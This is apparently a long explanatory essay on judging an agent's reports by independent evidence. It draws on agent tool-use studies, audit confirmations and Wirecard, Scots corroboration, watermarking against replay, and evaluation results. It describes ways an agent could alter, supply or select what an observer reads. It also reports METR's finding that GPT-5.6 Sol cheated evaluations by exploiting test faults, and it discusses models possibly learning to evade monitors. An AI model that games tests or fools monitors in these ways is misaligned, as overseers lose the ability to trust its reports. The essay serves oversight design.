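A language-model agent can also be the observer. When it calls a tool, the tool carries out the action and sends back a response, which is a report on the tool's own work. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish this response from the state the action leaves behind, and note that earlier researchers studying tool use assumed the two always agreed.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested what happens when a language model receives a false response about the result of its action. Some responses claimed success when the task had failed, and others claimed failure when it had succeeded. Each pair of runs used the same task, starting state, false response and model, but the model could check the actual result in only one of the two runs. Wang then compared the model's final claim with the actual state.

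Across 144 pairs of runs, letting the model check reduced the share of runs that ended in an incorrect claim by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5), a net reduction of 40 incorrect claims. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the model could check, so this is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than the comparison between telecom and the other domains.

| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
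|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.479 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

The size of the reduction depends on which faults Wang chose. Wang injected the false responses deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often real tools mislead agents. If a tool's responses were almost always accurate, checking would correct few claims, however well it worked.

The effect was larger in a smaller test where only some parts of a task succeeded and the response overstated the result. Checking increased the share of correct final claims by 0.519 over 27 pairs, with a wide interval of 0.259 to 0.778.

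Wang also explains why a more capable model sometimes still needs a reading. Suppose an agent sends a payment and gets no reply. The payment may have gone through before the connection failed, or it may never have started. If a missing reply is equally likely either way, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent cannot work out from it whether to pay again, however well it reasons.

An agent can sometimes take the next step safely without finding out what happened. For example, a payment system can give each request a unique number and refuse to process the same number twice, so the agent can resend the request. Protections of this kind reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points in 72 other pairs of runs. However, the agent still needs a reading to know whether the payment has arrived.

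GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing on Wang's measure, although its records show that it received the results of the checks and could use them. Even without them, its reports were cautious enough to avoid the incorrect claims that the test was designed to produce. This does not show that a careful observer can do without an independent reading, because the measure counts only incorrect claims, and an observer can avoid those by declining to say whether the job is done. The measure does not show whether checking let GPT-5.6 Sol give a definite answer more often. Someone waiting to cut into the pipe needs to know whether the valve is open, so a report that it may be open is not enough.

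## Choosing a channel and testing its independence

The flow meter calculation took the control probability, c, as given. At a real plant, observers have to estimate c by working out how the agent could influence what they see.

An agent can alter a reading on its way to the observer. A saboteur on the plant's network might change "open" to "closed" between the meter and the observer's screen.

An agent can also supply the information that the observer reads. If the observer looks up the valve in a maintenance record that the agent filled in, the record only repeats the agent's report, even though nobody has altered anything.

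The least obvious way is to select what the observer reads. Suppose the plant has twenty flow meters, and the agent tells the observer to check meter 7, which is on a pipe that has been dry for months. Meter 7 works and nobody has tampered with it, but it would show no flow whether the valve was open or closed. The agent can also select when the observer checks. In the telecom tasks described earlier, for example, the customer checked the phone only when the agent asked.

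An agent needs only one of these to control the result. Suppose the observer thinks that a compromised agent would have a 5% chance of being able to alter the reading, a 2% chance of supplying it and a 10% chance of choosing the meter (the numbers are invented). If the three are unrelated, then

c = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.16

which would cut the meter's likelihood ratio from 47.5 to less than 6. The cheapest improvement is for the observer to find the right meter on the plant's drawings instead of asking the agent, which brings c down to 0.07.

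### Tracing the channel backwards

The observer can look for these weaknesses by starting at the number on their own screen and asking, at each step, where it came from and whether the agent could reach that point. For the flow meter, the steps might be:

1. The screen shows a number from the plant's monitoring computer. Can the agent log in to that computer?
2. The computer receives the number over a network. Can the agent send messages that look as if they came from the meter?
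3. A transmitter converts the meter's signal into litres per minute, using stored settings. Can the agent change the settings?
4. The meter sits in a pipe. Who maintains it, and how does the observer know that it's the right pipe?
5. Water moves past the meter. Can the agent stop the water without closing the valve?

Working backwards follows the path the number actually takes. Someone who works forwards from the valve is likely to follow the path on the drawings, and could miss a laptop that a technician added last year to pass the readings along. If the observer doesn't know whether the agent can reach a point, they should assume it can until somebody has checked.

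The same exercise separates the four channels that the observer might use for the valve.

| Channel | Where the agent can reach it | What it misses even if nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Everywhere, because the agent writes it | Anything the agent got wrong |
| A position sensor on the valve, read through the agent | The message to the observer | Water passing through a bypass pipe |
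| The same sensor, read directly | The sensor itself, if the agent works at the valve | Water passing through a bypass pipe |
| The flow meter, read directly | Pumps and other valves on the same pipe | An open valve with no water behind it |

Some plants also keep a log that the agent can't edit, in which the valve's control unit records each command. This log is the weakest of these channels because it would show whether the agent sent the command to close but, like the light at Three Mile Island, it wouldn't show whether the valve moved.

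The two middle rows use the same device. If the sensor is already about as accurate as the flow meter, running a separate cable to it would help the observer much more than buying a better sensor.

The flow meter has the advantage of being some distance from where the agent works. But it is weak at the last step of the trace, because the agent may be able to stop the flow by switching off a pump while the valve is still open.

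### How auditors control a confirmation

Auditors have had to make this reasoning routine, because the company they are checking usually keeps the records, employs the staff who answer their questions and pays their fee. They check cash mainly through confirmations, which are written replies about an account that come directly from a third party such as a bank.

The current American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of public companies. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Under the standard, the auditor should choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. Each of these closes off a way for the company to influence the result:

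- A company that chose the items could leave out the account that doesn't exist.
- A company that sent the requests could send them to a friend.
- A company that received the replies could change the figures before passing them on.

The auditor should also check that the request has the right address and goes to someone who knows the answer, and should consider any sign that that person has a reason to mislead.

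If the bank sends its reply to the company, the auditor should ask the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor, and should treat the case as a nonresponse if nothing arrives. The company may well have forwarded the reply unaltered, but the auditor can't verify this, so the forwarded copy is worth little more than the company's own word. A reply given only by telephone also counts as a nonresponse.

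Some firms carry requests and replies electronically between auditors and banks. Before relying on one, the auditor should find out whether its safeguards against tampering work and whether the audited company could override them, for example because it owns part of the firm. If the company could override them, the auditor should not use that firm.

When a confirmation request states the balance, a bank clerk can sign it without checking the figure. A blank form asks the bank to fill in the balance, so the clerk has to look it up or invent one. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may provide more reliable evidence but might get fewer replies because they take more effort.

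Some requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, so the auditor has to treat silence as agreement. If 40% of customers who were sent a wrong balance would notice and write back, and nobody would dispute a correct one, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, in favor of the balance being correct. A dishonest company can also produce silence easily, since a letter that never arrives gets no reply. The standard does not allow auditors to rely on such requests alone.

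Auditors do not always follow these rules. According to a release published by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the board replaced its earlier standard after inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations. The board had also brought enforcement cases over auditors' failure to keep control of them. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, quotes Brian Fox, a former accountant, who says that as an auditor he never checked a mailing address, fax number or email, and that nobody told him to. Fox founded a company that sells an electronic alternative, so he has an interest in making the old method look bad. But Kahn also describes a case that supports him, in which Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, gave its auditors an address for a confirmation request that belonged to one of its own lawyers.

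### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, went bankrupt in 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. For several years, it had claimed that a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services, was holding large sums for it in escrow accounts. Its auditor, EY, asked the trustee about the money.

In February 2016, EY wrote to Citadelle to confirm the year-end 2015 balances. A Citadelle director, R Shanmugaratnam, answered in late March that the firm held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. The Irish Times (2023) reports that this truthful answer was an accident, caused by poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich.

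On 29 March, EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard replied that the trustee had been referring only to "direct cash" and that EY would surely receive another confirmation. Citadelle confirmed the balances the same day. Accounts differ on who received this second answer. The Irish Times reports that Citadelle emailed it to Wirecard, but according to court documents described in The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026), Shanmugaratnam emailed three letters to EY, which acknowledged them.

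The difference matters less than it might seem, because the problem began before anyone sent the letters. According to the same court documents, Shanmugaratnam had copied their wording from a document supplied by Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Traced backwards from EY, the path looks like this:

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| EY receives a letter confirming the balance | EY, if the letter came directly |
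| Citadelle puts the text on its letterhead and signs it | Citadelle |
| Somebody writes the text | Wirecard |
| A bank account holds the money | There was no such money |

If the letters did go straight to EY, EY had asked the trustee directly and received a direct reply, as the current American standard would require. That protected the letters from alteration but didn't help when the company under audit had written them. A blank form wouldn't have helped either, since Marsalek could have supplied the figures to put on it. Oliver Bellenhaus, another Wirecard executive, later told a court in Munich that he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations, which then went to Citadelle for forwarding to EY.

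Asking the bank directly would have bypassed both Wirecard and its trustee. Wirecard said the accounts were at OCBC, a large Singapore bank. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there.

EY has defended its approach by citing Singapore's bank secrecy laws and saying that it was legally required to rely on the trustee. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports that an EY auditor told German lawmakers that relying on trustees complied with the auditing rules. He may be right about the rules, but the trustee's letter could be no more independent than the trustee, whom Wirecard had chosen.

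The bank would not have been a perfect source either. By 2020, the money was supposedly in the Philippines, and EY had received statements from the trustees' banks that the accounts were real. Senior managers at those banks told EY in interviews that the documents were fake. Fox told Kahn that in many such frauds somebody inside a bank provides a false statement, but that person is rarely the one authorised to confirm accounts. If so, an auditor who independently finds the authorised person is much more likely to learn the truth than one who replies to whoever wrote to them.

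Wirecard's influence over the trustee also grew during the exchange. The first answer was true because nobody had yet told Shanmugaratnam what to write. EY then asked Wirecard to explain that answer, which let the company know which answer needed to change. An observer who estimates c before a check should expect it to rise if the agent learns what the check found and can still affect the next reading.

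A Singapore court convicted Shanmugaratnam over 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion, and in January 2026 sentenced him to ten years in prison. It sentenced James O'Sullivan, a British businessman who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) notes that both men intended to appeal.

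### Confessions in Scots law

A confession is a person's report of their own action, and a Scottish court cannot convict on it alone. The Scottish Government explains that an admission counts as only one source of evidence, however clear and voluntary it is. The SCCRC's *Submission Guidance* (2026), from the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in Scotland, restated the general rule in August 2026. Evidence from at least two separate sources must establish both that somebody committed the crime and that the accused was that person. Repeating the confession to a second police officer would add little, just as asking the agent again whether it succeeded adds little.

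Confessions that contain "special knowledge" are an exception, although the SCCRC says only that they are arguably one. The Scottish Government's example is a person who confesses to murder and tells the police where the body is hidden. The police can then look there, so the confession leads to evidence that does not depend on the suspect's honesty.

The value of special knowledge depends on where the suspect got it. Suppose an innocent person would have a 1 in 500 chance of guessing where the body was hidden. Naming the correct location then has a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of guilt. If there is also a 10% chance that an officer let the location slip during questioning, an innocent person could name it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 0.10, and the ratio falls to about 10. (This invented example leaves out innocent witnesses who saw the body being hidden.) A court that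 relies on special knowledge has to trace it to its source, just as the observer traces a meter reading.

Lawyers disagree about how much a second source has to prove. In *His Majesty’s Advocate against PK*, which the High Court of Justiciary decided on 25 September 2026, Scotland's chief prosecutor asked whether scientific evidence of intercourse can corroborate a complainer's account of rape. On its own, such evidence is equally consistent with consensual intercourse, so its likelihood ratio is 1 for consent, though it can be very high for whether intercourse took place. Roddy Dunlop, the elected leader of Scotland's advocates, argues in *The death of corroboration* that the decision has in effect abolished the requirement for corroboration, though this is his opinion of a very recent judgment. The same question applies to any claim with several parts, because a second source may strongly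 confirm one part without making the disputed part any more likely.

### Creating a failure on purpose

Tracing a channel on drawings of the system shows where an agent could interfere, but the drawings may be wrong. The observer can test the channel by creating a failure and checking whether it shows up in the reading.

Engineers could lock the valve open in a place where running water will do no harm, then tell the agent to close it. The flow meter should still read "open". If it reads "closed", either the meter has made one of its rare errors or something is influencing the reading.

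A saboteur who suspects a test will leave the meter alone. Write s for the probability that a compromised agent with control of the meter recognises the test and behaves. An "open" reading then has probability 0.98 if the agent can't control the meter and 0.98 × s if it can, so a passed test has a likelihood ratio of

1 / s

in favour of the agent not having control. If a saboteur recognises half the tests, each pass has a ratio of 2. An observer who starts with c at 0.5 would bring it down to 0.33 after one pass and 0.03 after five. A single "closed" reading would raise it from 0.5 to 0.96.

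If the saboteur recognises every test, s is 1 and passing provides no evidence, however many times the observer repeats the test. A test listed in the maintenance calendar is useless against a saboteur who reads it. The tests also have to vary. Five tests at the same hour on the first of the month are closer to one test than to five, because a saboteur who recognises one will recognise them all.

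The observer can avoid the problem of recognition by testing the access instead of the agent. They give a trusted engineer the agent's passwords, keys and permissions and ask the engineer to make the meter show a false reading. If the engineer succeeds, that proves the agent could alter the reading too. If the engineer fails, that is weaker evidence that the agent couldn't, since a saboteur might have more skill or time. Fu and colleagues did something similar when they had other software agents try to cheat the checks in *Incident-Arena*.

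### Challenges the agent cannot predict

A challenge tests the channel during the reading the observer needs, rather than on a separate occasion as a deliberate failure does. The observer makes a random change that should show up in a genuine reading, and keeps the choice secret from the agent.

The newspaper in the photograph mentioned earlier is a simple challenge, because nobody could have known its front page a week before. It rules out an old photograph, but not one edited after the newspaper came out.

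For the flow meter, the observer could add a small test line that feeds water into the pipe just before the meter. In each of ten minutes, they toss a coin and open the line if it lands heads. A working meter will show water in exactly the minutes when the line is open. An intruder playing back an old recording will match the pattern with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favour of live data over a recording.

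#### Physical watermarking

Pulses like these would be a nuisance in a plant that has to run smoothly. Physical watermarking uses the same idea but makes the random change small enough to be hidden by the readings' ordinary noise. Interest in it grew out of Stuxnet, malware that replayed normal readings to operators while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

Suppose the test line now runs constantly, and a controller raises or lowers its flow by a small amount, a, at every reading. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the secret sequence of choices, each of them +1 or −1 with equal probability. After subtracting the usual flow, a genuine reading is

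rᵢ = a × sᵢ + noise

The observer multiplies each reading by the secret choice that went with it and averages the results over n readings:

**score = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) / n**

With live data, sᵢ × sᵢ is always 1, so the watermark adds a to every term while the noise averages out. The score should be close to a. Replayed data contain an old sequence or none. An old choice agrees with the current one only half the time, so the terms cancel and the score should be close to 0.

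For example, if the controller varies the flow by 0.1 litres a minute and the meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, nobody looking at the readings would see a pattern. The observer accepts the data if the score is above 0.05, halfway between the two expected values. The table assumes that the noise is random from one reading to the next and that the recording contains an old watermark.

| Number of readings | Live data rejected | Replayed data accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
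|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.6% | 13.2% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 78 |
| 400 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% | over 100,000 |

The distance between the two expected scores, measured in standard deviations, is roughly a√n divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the watermark therefore requires four times as many readings to keep the same distance. An engineer has to decide how much disturbance the plant can tolerate and how long an intruder could do damage before the test detects them.

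Watermarking protects against little besides replay. An agent that can see the controller's choices can add the current watermark to an old recording. An agent can also hide a leak by subtracting a fixed amount from live readings, which leaves the watermark intact. A pass is strong evidence that the readings are live, but the observer needs other evidence that they are accurate.

### A final check that ignores the agent's account

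It is easy to check a software agent's work without giving the checker the agent's report. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a system that carries out long tasks on a desktop computer, such as filling in spreadsheets and importing calendars. When the main agent announces that it has finished, a separate model session starts with the original instruction and access to the machine. The session doesn't receive the correct answer, or the agent's messages, plan or reasons for thinking that the task is complete.

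The checker reads the stored files instead of the screen, because a spreadsheet can display the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. It must also find the file or application named in the instruction on its own and reject evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created, so that the agent can't choose what the checker reads. In one case, the agent downloaded all 14 calendar events but saved only 8 of them in the calendar, and a checker that looked at the download would have passed the task.

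Yang and colleagues tested the system on 108 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent. In 105 of them, the agent declared that it had finished, and the check ran.

| Final verdict | Task fully correct | Task not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

The checker wrongly passed 68 of 76 imperfect results, or about 90%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of (28/29)/(68/76), or 1.08, so it raises the probability that the task is fully correct from 27.6% to 29.2%. A pass is weaker evidence of success than Claude Code's own declarations of success in the robot-arm tasks. A fail is about three times as likely for an imperfect result as for a correct one, but this estimate is based on only nine fails.

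Yang and colleagues attribute the checker's wrong passes to the agent and checker making the same mistakes. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the checker will work out the same wrong answer and find it in the file. The agent could not have persuaded the checker, which never saw what the agent had said. Only 14 of the 68 wrong passes involved the kind of problem the check was designed to catch, such as a missing file or an unsaved change.

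The table also understates what the checker found, because it counts only the last verdict. When the checker rejected a result, the agent could try again, for up to three rounds. The agent retried 28 tasks, so at least 19 of them passed after an earlier rejection. Six of the 28 ended up fully correct. In one of these, the checker noticed that the agent had taken a sales lead's status from an outdated record, and the agent corrected it from a newer email. As with surgical counts, the tally omits faults fixed because of the check. The system completed about 25 tasks without the check and 29 with it, which suggests a real benefit but could be chance.

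For an observer deciding whether to believe a final pass, though, the last verdict matters most. These figures also come from ordinary mistakes. The checker runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent trying to deceive it might have access to more of the channel than these tasks show.

### A score the agent can influence

Tests of AI models usually rely on a program that scores the result. The score is independent of the model's own report, but the model still partly controls it if it can get a passing score without doing the task.

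METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

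| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable for horizons as long as 270 hours.

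Counting the attempts as failures is METR's usual method and the most sensible of the three for judging whether the model did the work, but it depends on METR noticing the cheating. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model always passes the tasks it can solve and cheats its way to a pass on 20% of the tasks it can't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5, as evidence that the model solved the task. If METR catches three-quarters of the cheating, the model passes only 5% of the tasks it can't solve, and the ratio rises to 20. The evaluator's ability to detect cheating is therefore part of the channel, and a model that hid its cheating better would make the score weaker evidence.

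METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR states that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of that review, and there is no evidence that OpenAI tried to influence them. Even so, these two ties to OpenAI make the finding less independent, and METR itself warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

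A monitor can also lose its independence gradually. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, and that the company had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which might have taught it to conceal its intentions. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The absence of detected misbehaviour is good evidence only if the monitor would probably have caught a misbehaving model, and each round of training can change that probability even if the monitor stays the same.

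## When a second confirmation adds weight

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a story in the morning paper and buys more copies of the same edition to check it. Every new copy would match the first even if the story were false. Likewise, hearing from three people that the valve is closed may add nothing to the agent's own report if all three got it from the agent.

### Followers and rumours

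Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how far the number of experts on one side of a question should sway somebody who can't judge the question directly. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write X for the guru's belief in a claim H, and Y for a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

**P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | H, X) / P(Y | not-H, X)**

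The same rule combined the agent's report with the meter reading. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1/1 and the follower's belief adds nothing, and neither do the beliefs of a thousand followers. Rumours work the same way if everyone who passes one on accepts it uncritically.

Goldman points out that a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 80% or 40% of the time still adds no weight if the percentage is the same whether the opinion is true or false. He calls this follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

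Suppose a supervisor at the plant signs the agent's reports of closed valves. She inspects a quarter of the valves, refuses to sign the report for any she finds open, and signs the reports for the uninspected valves without looking. Given the agent's report, she signs with probability 1 if the valve is closed and 0.75 if it is open, so her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If she inspected nine valves in ten, the ratio would be 10, and if she inspected none, it would be 1. The signature looks the same in all three cases, so the observer has to find out what she does before signing.

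Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add some weight. The second person may reach it without going through the first, as an eyewitness on another corner does. Or they may check the first person's reasons for flaws and agree only after finding none. In both cases, the second person had some chance of noticing an error the first person missed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that experts' opinions are independent and simply count them. Goldman replied that experts in one field very often take their views from the same third party, even if they don't influence each other directly. His reply seems right for the valve. An observer who wrongly treats three repetitions as independent raises the odds more than the evidence supports, and asking each person how they know usually takes little effort.

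A smaller group can outweigh a larger one. If ten people repeat one witness whose statement has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent witnesses of the same quality contradict them, the evidence favours the two by 16 to 4, because the ten count as a single witness.

A shared interest can also bias sources in the same direction, even if they never communicate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded research on better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But if ten company-funded reports on a drug are favourable, some of them might have been favourable however well the drug worked.

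### Copying that still counts

The kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless is harder to define than it looks. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the other. The cheat has reason to side with Beth and Chad, unless Chad copied from Beth.

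The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that the fact that someone copied an answer doesn't settle whether their agreement adds weight. If Chad checked Beth's answer before adopting it, his agreement plainly adds weight. It can also add weight if he never looked at the question but checked that Beth was good at logic before copying her.

A calculation with invented numbers supports this. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Beth is equally likely to be a strong student, who gets 90% of such questions right, or a guesser, who gets 50% right. Her overall chance of being right is 70%, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Chad looks up her past marks and correctly judges which kind of student she is 80% of the time. He copies her answer if he thinks she is strong and otherwise leaves the question blank.

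- If Beth's answer is right, Chad copies it with probability 0.41/0.70, or 59%.
- If Beth's answer is wrong, Chad copies it with probability 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Chad's copying therefore has a ratio of 1.95 and raises the cheat's confidence in the answer from 70% to 82%. The extra evidence comes from Beth's marks. If the cheat already knew that Chad had rated Beth as strong, seeing him copy her would add nothing. Barnett points out that Chad's good opinion of Beth would count just as much if he fell ill and missed the exam.

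Lackey agreed that Chad's answer is worthless if he copies blindly, but for a different reason. She argued that someone who copies without considering whether the source is reliable forms beliefs irrationally, so Chad is no longer Beth's equal as a judge of the question. On her view, this explains why his answer is worthless without the claim that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett replies that people can be equals in rationality or in accuracy. A blind copier is as accurate as the person they copy, so lower accuracy can't be the reason for ignoring them. He also gives an example in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say a particular chicken is male, and the one person says it is female.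 The sensible conclusion is that the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions all applied the same method to the same chicken and were bound to agree.

Barnett therefore calls one opinion completely dependent on another if an observer who learned the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This definition covers blind copiers and people who share a method, but Chad's opinion still carries some weight if he might have rated Beth as a guesser.

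A second opinion can be worthless even when nobody could predict it with certainty, as another of Barnett's examples shows. Chad rolls a die. If he rolls a six, he gives the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. If Beth is reliable, Chad will be right more often than not. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Barnett handles this case by separating what Chad's answer reveals about Beth from what it reveals about the die.

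Goldman's comparison is simpler to apply here. Once Beth has answered, Chad agrees with her with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement has a ratio of 1. Lackey rejected Goldman's account too, but it gives the right result in all of these cases, including those Lackey used to show that copying can carry evidence. An observer should ask whether the second source would have been less likely to agree if the first were wrong. Copying suggests that the answer is no, but doesn't prove it.

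The same person's agreement can also add weight in one case and not in another. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth when she marks an answer as 90% certain and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement therefore adds weight only when she is less sure. A supervisor who looks at valves only when the agent sounds hesitant would leave the agent's most confident false reports unchecked.

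### Sources that are wrong together

Barnett's cases can be put on one scale. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each of two sources is right 5/6 of the time, whichever answer is correct. Write w for the probability that both are wrong. The probability that both are right is then 2/3 + w, and their agreement has a likelihood ratio of

**(2/3 + w) / w**

One source alone has a ratio of 5 and justifies a confidence of 83%.

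| How the two sources are related | w | Likelihood ratio when they agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always copies the other | 1/6 | 5 | 83% |
| They share half of their errors | 1/12 | 9 | 90% |
| Independent | 1/36 | 25 | 96% |
| They rarely err together | 1/100 | 68 | 98.5% |
| They never err together | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

Each source is equally accurate in every row, so no one could tell from their individual records which row applies. Someone has to check both sources on the same cases and count how often they fail together. The need for this is especially easy to overlook with automated checkers, because separate programs can share a method without their users knowing it.

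The last two rows show that a second source can add more weight than an independent one would. Barnett describes two people whose strengths lie in different areas, so at least one of them is good at any given question. They will disagree more often than independent sources would, but their agreement is stronger evidence.

The valve sensor and the flow meter also complement each other, because a bypass pipe makes only the sensor misleading and a stopped pump makes only the meter misleading.

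### Repeating a measurement

Scientists generally prefer varied evidence. In 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that apparently travelled faster than light, and said they were looking forward to independent measurements. Another group, ICARUS, could test the claim using its own detector and neutrinos from the same source at CERN. A fault in OPERA's detector would not affect ICARUS's measurement, although a fault in the beam might have misled both groups. CERN eventually traced the anomaly to OPERA's equipment.

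In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) uses the two experiments as an example of partly independent sources. The variety-of-evidence thesis is that, all else being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann gave a counterexample by showing that two positive readings from one instrument can support a hypothesis more strongly than one positive reading from each of two instruments.

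In a simplified version of their model, r is again the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable one, which answers at random, gives a positive result. Two positive results have these likelihood ratios:

- from one instrument: [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]
- from two instruments: [r + (1 − r)a]² / [(1 − r)a]²

The term r appears once in the first formula because the instrument is either reliable both times or unreliable both times. The results below assume that r and a are both 0.1 and that the hypothesis has even odds.

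| | Before any result | After two positives from one instrument | After one positive from each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Belief in the hypothesis | 50% | 92% | 82% |
| Belief that a given instrument is reliable | 10% | 85% | 43% |

The repeated result from the single instrument adds more weight because it is better evidence that the instrument works. Agreement between two instruments is weaker evidence that either one works, because either could be unreliable while the other works.

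The order reverses when r and a are both 0.5. Two positives from one instrument then have a ratio of 5, compared with 9 from two instruments. A random instrument would give two positives in a row a quarter of the time instead of 1%, so repetition is weaker evidence that the instrument works. The observer also had more confidence in the instrument to begin with, so that confidence has less room to rise.

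#### Instruments that are wrong in the same way every time

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source eventually gives conflicting reports. Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely do this. He imagines calculating a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment rates, then running the same command again on the same data. The result may be misleading, perhaps because a third factor drives both, but it will be equally misleading the second time.

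He therefore replaces the random instrument with a biased one. If it is unreliable, it either always gives a positive result, with probability a, or always gives a negative one. One positive result now has a ratio of

**[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]**

and a second from the same instrument leaves that ratio unchanged. A positive result from a separate instrument squares it. With r and a at 0.1, the same instrument gives 2.1 however often the observer uses it, and two instruments give 4.5. The single instrument's advantage has disappeared, and Claveau shows that two fully independent instruments always do better in this model.

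Which model applies depends on why a source might be unreliable. Bovens and Hartmann's model is close to the case of a gauge that jumps at random because of a loose wire, so repeating the reading is a sensible test. Claveau's is closer for a gauge with a bent needle or an agent that always reports success. For that agent, a is 1 and the two models agree. One source has a ratio of 1/(1 − r) however many times it reports, while n independent sources have a ratio of 1/(1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.9, a hundred reports from one agent give a ratio of 10, while one report from each of two independent agents gives 100.

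### Readings that agree too well

Both models assume that a reliable instrument never errs. Osimani and Landes (2021) drop this assumption in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. Their reliable instruments make occasional random errors, and their unreliable ones favour positive results but don't always give them. Osimani and Landes point out that a long run of identical results from one instrument never looks "too good to be true" in Bovens and Hartmann's model, although in practice it often should.

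The flow meter can illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it works, with its usual rates of 0.95 and 0.02, and a 10% chance that it is stuck on "closed". Suppose also that a working meter's errors are independent from one reading to the next. The likelihood ratio of n "closed" readings in a row is then

**(0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.02ⁿ + 0.1)**

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
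|---|---|
| One "closed" reading | 8.1 |
| Two in a row from the same meter | 9.1 |
| Three in a row | 8.7 |
| Ten in a row | 6.4 |
| Fifty in a row | 1.7 |
| One from each of two independent meters | 65 |

The second reading helps a little because it nearly rules out a chance error by a working meter. After that, further agreement weakens the evidence. A working meter misreads one closed valve in twenty, so fifty readings without an "open" suggest that the meter is stuck. Reading a second meter once would add far more certainty.

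This depends on the errors being random. If a working meter that misreads a valve once will misread it every time, an unbroken run of matching readings is no reason for suspicion, but the readings after the first add almost no evidence.

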